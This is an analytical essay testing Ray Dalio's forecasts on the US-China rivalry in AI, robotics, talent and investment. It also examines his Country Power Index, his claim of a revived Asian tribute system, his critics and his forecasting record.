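China clearly has more users, but these figures don't show that a larger share of its people use AI. They also give little indication of whether companies have reorganized their work around it, which is presumably what matters most for national power. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The target supports Dalio's account of what Beijing wants, but it doesn't show how widely AI is used. His claim that China is ahead in deployment may be true of factories and payment apps, but for office work the evidence that the United States is ahead is at least as strong.

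The evidence for Dalio's view is much stronger in robotics. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. Chinese companies also dominate the much newer business of humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree accounted for more than 9,000, while Tesla and Figure, the best-known American makers, shipped about 150 each.

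Most industrial robots still repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so installing more of them doesn't by itself put a country ahead in intelligent machines. Some of Unitree's humanoids also carry Nvidia processors. But a country that builds robots in large numbers can test new software on them cheaply, and China has a very large lead in production.

### Talent

Dalio's view of American talent holds only if foreigners keep coming. Stanford's 2026 index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. If that continues, the country will lose what Dalio considers its greatest advantage.

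The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. The United States is therefore more at risk from a shortage of newcomers than from an exodus, and a shortage would take years to affect the quality of its models.

China also depends less on people who trained abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied about 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. One lab can't represent a whole country, but DeepSeek did more than any other lab to change American opinions about Chinese AI.

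### Testing the forecast of 2020

Dalio forecast that China would be in a much stronger position in technology by September 2030. By his own account, this was not true of AI when the forecast period began in September 2025, since he still considered the United States ahead in the most advanced chips that year. It is still not true in December 2026, because the strongest public models are American and American labs have stronger unreleased ones.

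Dalio's forecast was about technology in general, however, and China looks stronger if the comparison includes batteries, electric cars, solar panels and robots. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks the most-cited research papers, ranked China first in 66 of 74 critical technologies at the end of 2025. Papers are an early sign of ability, and some of those leads may never turn into products. Even so, this broader comparison supports his forecast better than AI does.

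The forecast also depended on events continuing as they had been going. Two years later the United States cut off China's access to advanced chips, the kind of interruption Dalio had warned about. If China is not far ahead by 2030, he can fairly say that the condition was not met, which makes the forecast difficult to prove wrong.

Dalio expected China to gain from collecting far more data per person, in a population more than four times as large as that of the US. Data about shopping, payments and movements is useful for recommending products or for surveillance, but it doesn't help much in training the models that now lead the field. Those models learned mostly from text, much of it in English and on the public internet, and then from practice on problems with checkable answers. His argument may be stronger in robotics, where companies need recordings of physical work and Chinese factories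 can supply them.

Dalio also wrote that China had about eight times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics going into technology careers as the United States. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, later put the number of such graduates in 2020 at 3.57 million in China and 820,000 in the United States. That ratio of 4.4 is almost the same as the ratio of the two populations, so China was not training engineers at a higher rate per person, although having many more of them matters in a contest of total strength.

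Dalio was most wrong about money. In 2020 he thought that the resources going into AI and related technologies were "far greater" in China. Stanford's 2026 index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state money, which is important in China. But *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues, counts about $184 billion of investment by Chinese government funds in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, which is less than American private investors put in during 2025 alone.

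China nearly caught up in AI models despite spending far less. Dalio was right that Chinese AI would improve quickly, though mostly for reasons he didn't give. Chinese labs learned to do more with less computing power, and American labs had already shown them what would work.

### Will cheap AI win, as cheap electric cars did?

When Dalio called AI a utility in China, Saacks compared the policy to how Chinese companies such as BYD had come to dominate electric cars. In January 2025, Dalio himself compared it to solar panels, "where profit doesn't matter".

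In March 2026, Dalio said that powerful and very cheap Chinese tools could put pressure on American companies spending billions in the hope of large returns (Lee, 2026, *Ray Dalio says AI is 'eating everything'*). He still saw a bubble in September (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). Chinese labs with state support could outlast a crash that ruined American ones.

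The best evidence for the comparison comes from people who oppose American use of Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

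Estimates of Chinese models' market share differ widely. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found in *State of AI* (2025) that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of the service's traffic over a year, and almost 30% in some weeks. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Chinese open models made up about 1% of American companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. OpenRouter attracts developers looking for low prices, and Menlo has a financial interest in a competitor of the Chinese models, so the true share was probably between the two. Both figures are a year old, and the House report suggests that the share has grown.

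Selling AI models is also a different business from selling cars. BYD earns money on each car and lowers its costs by building more of them. Moonshot earns nothing when an American company downloads Kimi and runs it on rented American servers, because the company pays the cloud provider and Nvidia instead. To sell the service themselves, Chinese companies need many good chips, which export controls make scarce. Customers can also replace a model more easily than a car, although the House chairs would say this gets harder once a company has built its products around a model.

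Chinese AI companies also behave as if profit matters. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and a month later Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. Alibaba gives away many models but has kept the weights of its strongest ones private. Solar power is a warning, because Chinese companies took more than 80% of world panel production and then lost billions of dollars in a price war with each other. Beijing may be content with that outcome in AI, but the companies' shareholders probably won't be.

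### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

Dalio's comparison with electricity resembles an argument by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that people who study rising powers pay too much attention to which country invents a technology or dominates the new industry around it. Some technologies, such as electricity and computers, are useful in almost every industry. Their largest benefits go to the country that adopts them most widely, and come decades later, after ordinary companies have learned to use them.

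Ding's historical cases support this fairly well. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan took over much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American companies adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones, and productivity grew faster in the United States in the 1990s. Ding thinks these outcomes depended more on a large supply of ordinary engineers and close ties between universities and industry than on a small group of brilliant inventors.

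If Ding is right, Dalio is right to care about deployment, and a few months' lead in models matters little. But Ding draws a different conclusion about China. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) argued that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and that people who looked only at its inventions overestimated its power. Cheap open-weight models have become common since then and may have reduced the problem, but the figures on how many people use AI don't yet show that China has solved it.

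Ding's theory also conflicts with Dalio's story about the atomic bomb. A country can win by surprise with a weapon it keeps secret, but millions of people have to use a technology before it makes a whole economy more productive, which lets rivals study it. Dalio uses both ideas without explaining which one applies to AI. The two ideas lead to different policies, because secrecy protects a weapon but slows the spread of a useful tool.

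When DoorDash, one of the House chairs' examples, uses a Chinese model to run its business more cheaply, the American economy gets the productivity gain, and Moonshot or Alibaba may receive nothing. China could gain influence if American companies came to depend on new versions, but it could not take back models they had already downloaded.

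## How the technology war fits the forecast of American decline

Dalio forecasts that the United States will keep losing power relative to China. The technology war plays a small part in the figures behind that forecast. By 2024 he rated China almost equal to the United States in technology but clearly weaker overall, mainly because of American finance and the dollar.

### How the Country Power Index works

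Dalio (2024) says he first built the index to help Bridgewater estimate how fast economies would grow over the next ten years. Officials in several countries then began using it to judge their own policies, and he adapted it for them.

Dalio combines hundreds of statistics for each country into gauges, most of which show how far the country is from the average, in standard deviations. He then weights the gauges and converts the result into a score from 0 to 1. In *Country Power Index 2022*, Dalio (2022) used 18 gauges and said he had designed the score to capture "who would win in a competition or war".

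Eight of the gauges are his main measures of power: education, innovation and technology, cost competitiveness, military strength, trade, economic output, financial markets, and reserve currency status. The others include debt, internal conflict, infrastructure and natural resources. The table compares the 2021 book with the latest edition, *The Great Powers Index* (Dalio, 2024).

| | US, 2021 | China, 2021 | US, 2024 | China, 2024 |
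|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Innovation and technology | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Economic output | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Military strength | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Financial markets | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Reserve currency | 1.7 | −0.7 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Forecast growth per year | 1.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 4.0% |

Dalio changed the method between editions, so the table is not a reliable record of change. China's overall score is 0.05 higher than in the book, yet the 2024 edition describes China's relative power as flat over the previous three years.

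### What technology adds to the score

The innovation gauge relies on broad statistics. Dalio cites several for China, including 61% of the world's patent applications, 24% of its research spending and 24% of its researchers. Patent applications are a poor guide to quality, since Chinese local governments long paid companies to file them. None of these statistics measure who has the best AI model or who can make the chips to train it.

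Technology also explains very little of the American lead. In an unweighted sum of the eight main measures for 2024, the United States is ahead by 5.0 points. Technology accounts for 0.1 points, while financial markets and the reserve currency account for 2.5 each. The two countries are level on the other six measures combined, including technology, because China's cheaper production and larger trade offset America's stronger military and universities.

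China had nearly caught up on Dalio's own measure of technology while its financial rating had fallen, which fits poorly with his claim that the winner of the technology war wins the other wars. He has a reasonable answer, which is that the measures change at different times. In his typical cycle, education and inventiveness improve early in a country's rise, while the loss of reserve-currency status comes late in its decline. On this view, the American lead consists mostly of the advantages that disappear last. But if those advantages take decades to disappear, winning the technology war would not bring a quick victory like the one in his atomic bomb story.

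### The comparison of blocs in 2023

The index rates countries one at a time, but great powers usually fight with allies. In 2023 Dalio compared an American bloc with a Chinese one. He multiplied each country's strength by how closely it was aligned with one side, then added up each side's total. The American side led by roughly 60 to 40.

The answer depends heavily on the alignment figures. One illustration uses the 2024 scores and counts the eurozone, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Canada as American allies, and Russia as China's. The split in America's favor is then 53 to 47 if no ally helps, 67 to 33 if every ally counts at half its strength, and 73 to 27 if every ally counts in full. Dalio's 60 to 40 suggests that he either counted more countries on China's side or expected fairly weak support from America's allies.

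If Japan and South Korea moved from half-hearted support for Washington to half-hearted support for Beijing, the American share would fall from 67% to 55% without any change in technology. In 2026 Dalio came to believe that something like this was starting.

### What exactly Dalio forecasts

Dalio forecasts a relative decline, in which the American economy keeps growing but more slowly than China's. In his June 2026 essay, he called China "a nearly comparable power" and expected a "bipolar, power-based, hierarchical order", meaning a world with two leading powers. He has said that comparable power does not mean a Chinese victory.

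The growth figures are the easiest part of the forecast to test. If China's economy grew by 4.0% a year and America's by 1.4%, China's would gain about 29% on America's between 2024 and 2034. But Dalio found that in the three years before the 2024 edition, the United States had grown by 3.1% a year and China by 4.3%. At those rates, China would gain only about 12% in ten years. Some of the American growth was recovery from the pandemic, so those three years may be a poor guide to the next decade.

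AI is an obvious reason American growth might stay high. Dalio wrote in 2024 that AI could greatly raise productivity "in virtually every activity" or do great damage if people handle it badly. He does not seem to have published an estimate of how far it could slow or reverse the American decline. His growth formula gives AI little influence, because innovation has a weight of 3% in his estimate of growth per worker, the same as bureaucracy, compared with 35% for debt.

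To keep its relative position, the United States would need AI to raise its annual growth by 2.6 percentage points more than it raises China's. This is nearly twice the total growth that Dalio expects from the American economy. Such a large difference also seems unlikely to last if rivals copy good ideas in about six months, as he believes. AI could make Americans much richer without doing much to improve their position relative to China.

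### The early stages of a world war

In an essay TIME published on April 9, 2026, Dalio treated the rivalry as part of a larger conflict, arguing that "we are in the early stages of a world war" that would not end soon. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarized the sides as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea against the United States and its allies. Dalio thought a two-week ceasefire with Iran had misled investors into expecting a quick return to normal.

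Dalio also described a 13-step path to a world war and placed the world at step 9, according to Punjab Kesari's *Current conflicts resemble ‘early stages of world war’ in history* (2026). He judged China and Russia to be the relative winners so far (Particle.news' *Ray Dalio Says the World Is in an Early ‘World War’*). His main worry about the United States was that it had become the "most overextended" major power (New Kerala's *Ray Dalio Warns Current Conflicts Mirror "Early Stages of World War"*). In this account, technology is one of several areas of conflict, and China is winning mostly because the United States has too many commitments.

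"World war" is a loose term here. The fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East involves great powers and their weapons, but American and Chinese forces are not fighting each other, so most people would call this a dangerous period rather than a world war.

### Hormuz, Suez and the tribute system

After spending a month in Asia, Dalio reported in the June essay that America's handling of Iran's seizure of the Strait of Hormuz had led leaders there to doubt the American public's stamina for war and to conclude that the country could not sustain a war on two fronts. In a May interview reported by Fortune (2026), he had said that countries that once relied on America's roughly 750 military sites abroad increasingly doubted that it would fight for them.

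Dalio compares this with the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalized the canal, Britain, France and Israel invaded. Britain soon withdrew, and many people saw that it was no longer a world power.

The comparison with Suez works as a story about reputation, but Britain gave way largely because the pound was in trouble and Washington refused to help until British forces withdrew. The United States owes 99% of its debts in its own currency, by Dalio's figures, and no friendly creditor has comparable leverage over it. Suez is also poor evidence for the power of technology, since Britain withdrew even though it had nuclear weapons and Egypt did not.

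Dalio also argues that China's export earnings have given its companies and state banks huge sums to invest, and that they are reluctant to hold American assets that Washington could freeze. He expects Asian governments to respond to American weakness and Chinese wealth by entering a modern tribute system, in which they acknowledge China's primacy in return for trade and good relations. He sees the many recent visits by foreign leaders to Beijing as the beginning of this system.

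Dalio expects China to get its way mostly without fighting. He compares the American approach to chess, where the aim is to kill the opponent, and the Chinese approach to Go, where players surround territory. China would reward friendly governments and deny unfriendly ones something they want. As a test case, he predicted that President Trump would delay the planned arms sales to Taiwan and eventually drop them.

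An independent measure partly supports this. *United States* (2026), part of an index of power in Asia by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that America's lead over China was the smallest since the index began in 2018. It attributed this to the Iran war, tariffs and the treatment of allies. But the United States still ranked first, which fits poorly with Dalio's claim that China is already significantly more powerful in East Asia.

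### Where technology enters the argument

In September 2025, Dalio was still saying that the winner of the technology war would "win all wars" (Fortune, 2025). Nine months later, he described China winning a large geopolitical contest without first winning the technology war. His explanation relied almost entirely on American willpower, Chinese export earnings and the habits of Chinese diplomacy.

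Technology enters Dalio's forecast mainly through the threat to Taiwan's chips, a threat that does not depend on China leading in AI. If anything, being ahead in AI makes the United States more vulnerable. In the essay, Dalio also praises China's policy of treating AI as a cheap utility, but he does not say how much power this brings.

The two arguments could still be consistent if technology produces the export earnings, as it does with electric cars and solar panels. But technology would then matter as a source of income, which is much closer to Jeffrey Ding's theory than to the idea of a secret weapon.

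### Critics of the tribute system

Arnaud Bertrand, a French entrepreneur who writes about China, argues in *Is Ray Dalio correct that China is reviving the tribute system?* that Dalio has the old system almost backwards, because China paid the tributaries. Envoys brought cheap local products and went home with silk, porcelain and silver worth dozens of times as much. Most importantly, they gained the right to trade at Chinese ports. Tribute was so profitable that people invented countries to claim the benefits, and in 1523 two rival Japanese delegations fought a battle in the port of Ningbo over whose credentials were valid.

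Bertrand also objects that Dalio mixes two traditions. The tribute system was Confucian and aimed to win people over through virtue, whereas *The Art of War* came from a separate school of strategists. Bertrand thinks that without the Chinese terms, Dalio is making the familiar Western argument about a rising power and a declining power.

Bertrand and Dalio agree more than this suggests. Bertrand accepts that power in Asia is shifting and that some form of tribute order is returning. He says China punishes countries by withdrawing trade, as it did with Australia in 2020 and has recently done with Japan. Dalio likewise writes that the stronger power should treat the weaker one well and usually punishes it by denying it what it wants.

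Dalio and Bertrand mainly disagree about China's trade surplus, which was about $1.2 trillion in goods in 2025. Dalio counts it as a strength. Bertrand thinks it endangers the arrangement, because other countries accept China's central position only if they can sell to it. Bertrand seems right, since a government in Bangkok or Jakarta has less reason to defer to Beijing if Chinese imports ruin local factories.

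Some historians go further than Bertrand. Peter Perdue of Yale has argued that no single tribute system ever existed, and that Chinese dynasties treated their neighbors in very different ways. Ming China invaded Vietnam in 1406 and occupied it for two decades. Dalio acknowledges that China sometimes took control of border states, but such exceptions matter a great deal to Vietnam or Taiwan. He also writes that he presents Chinese culture as Chinese leaders have described it to him, and those leaders have an interest in describing their country as peaceful.

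### The choice of cases and weights

Dalio's pattern of decline is based on few examples. His chart of changing world orders covers the Dutch, British and American empires and then China, so it includes only two completed handovers of power. Another chart aligns empires by the year of their peak, but nobody can identify a peak until long afterwards.

Dalio uses a larger sample for conflict inside countries, covering nine great powers and about 2,200 years of combined history. When more than 80% of a country's economic measures were bad, the chance of a civil war, rebellion or revolution within five years was 30%, compared with 12% when fewer than 40% were bad. Bad conditions raise the risk, but even in the worst group most countries avoided such conflict over the next five years.

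It is also hard to tell which stage Dalio thinks we are in. In February 2026 he said that the world was in Stage 6 (Business Today, 2026), but in March he wrote that we were in Stage 5 (Fortune, 2026). These statements may both be correct, because he has separate cycles for order within countries and between them. But with two cycles, one of them can easily fit whatever happens.

The weights are open to dispute too. Dalio's country pages show weights for the growth forecast but not for the strength score. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that adding up a country's total resources exaggerates the power of populous countries, which must spend much of what they produce on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. He multiplies GDP by GDP per person instead, which gives China about a tenth of America's power. This seems far too low for a country that can compete in AI and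 build more ships than anyone else, but it shows how much the result depends on the method. Dalio also publishes a per-person version of his score, in which the United States gets 0.71 and China 0.30.

### China's debt, ageing and slower catch-up

In March 2024 Dalio warned that China faced a "100-year big storm" of debt, wealth gaps, conflict with the United States, natural disasters and technological change, Business Insider reported. A year earlier, some local governments in Yunnan province had barely enough money to pay wages, according to Chinese media reports relayed in SinoInsider's *Yunnan local govts publicly acknowledge their debt crisis*.

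Dalio's 2024 index puts China's total debt outside the financial sector at 281% of GDP, compared with 265% in the United States. Yet it rates China's debt burden as far lighter, with scores of −0.2 for China and −1.9 for the United States, partly because China has more foreign assets than foreign debts, while the United States has the reverse. That protects China from foreign creditors, but it does not help a town in Yunnan that cannot pay its teachers.

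Ageing may matter more in the long run. Dalio expects China's working-age population to shrink by 0.4% a year over the decade while America's grows by 0.2%. The United Nations projects that China's total population will fall by more than half by 2100. Robots could replace some of the missing workers, but not their demand for apartments or their pension contributions.

Since Dalio published his book forecasting American decline, China's economy has fallen further behind America's by the most common measure, GDP at market exchange rates. According to World Bank figures, it was about 75% as large as America's in 2021 and about 64% as large in 2024. Fortune's report of the May 2026 interview gave a figure of 60% to 70%.

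Dalio could fairly reply that the fall happened because American prices rose much faster than Chinese ones and the dollar strengthened. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's economy grew from about 120% of America's to about 130%. Market exchange rates matter more for buying foreign chips, while local prices matter more for paying soldiers and building ships. The record therefore supports a Chinese rise in production, but not in the ability to buy from the rest of the world.

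### Dalio's ties to China and his record

Critics have long suspected that business affects Dalio's judgment of China. In late 2021 Bridgewater raised about $1.25 billion for a new Chinese fund. Soon after, a CNBC interviewer asked Dalio about investing in a country whose government made people disappear, and he compared that government to a strict parent. Senator Mitt Romney called his response "a sad moral lapse". Dalio then said he had answered sloppily and had not meant to dismiss human rights.

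Dalio (2023) also defended his motives more generally, writing that he had spent nearly 40 years going to China "not in the pursuit of money" but for meaningful work and relationships. He sold his last stake in Bridgewater in 2025, which weakens the financial objection. He also predicted a storm in China and kept ranking the United States first, which someone who only wanted to please Beijing would be unlikely to do.

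Dalio's friendships may be a bigger problem than his investments, because much of his evidence about what Asian leaders think comes from private conversations that nobody else can check. Those leaders choose what to tell a famous investor who will repeat it to a large audience. His access is useful for learning what Beijing wants people to believe about its intentions, but it is less reliable as evidence of what Beijing actually intends.

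Dalio admits in the June essay that he has been wrong in markets about a third of the time and that there is "a significant chance that I am wrong now". His best-known mistake was also about American decline. In 1982 he predicted a debt-driven depression just as a long boom in American shares was beginning, and he had to let all his employees go.

Being right two-thirds of the time is excellent for an investor who makes many separate bets, but a forecast that needs several judgments to be right together is less reliable at that rate. If Dalio's forecast of a tribute system depended on four independent judgments, each with a two-thirds chance of being correct, all four would be correct only about 20% of the time. His judgments are connected, so the true figure is probably higher, but he cannot diversify a forecast about the world order as he diversified his investments across many markets.
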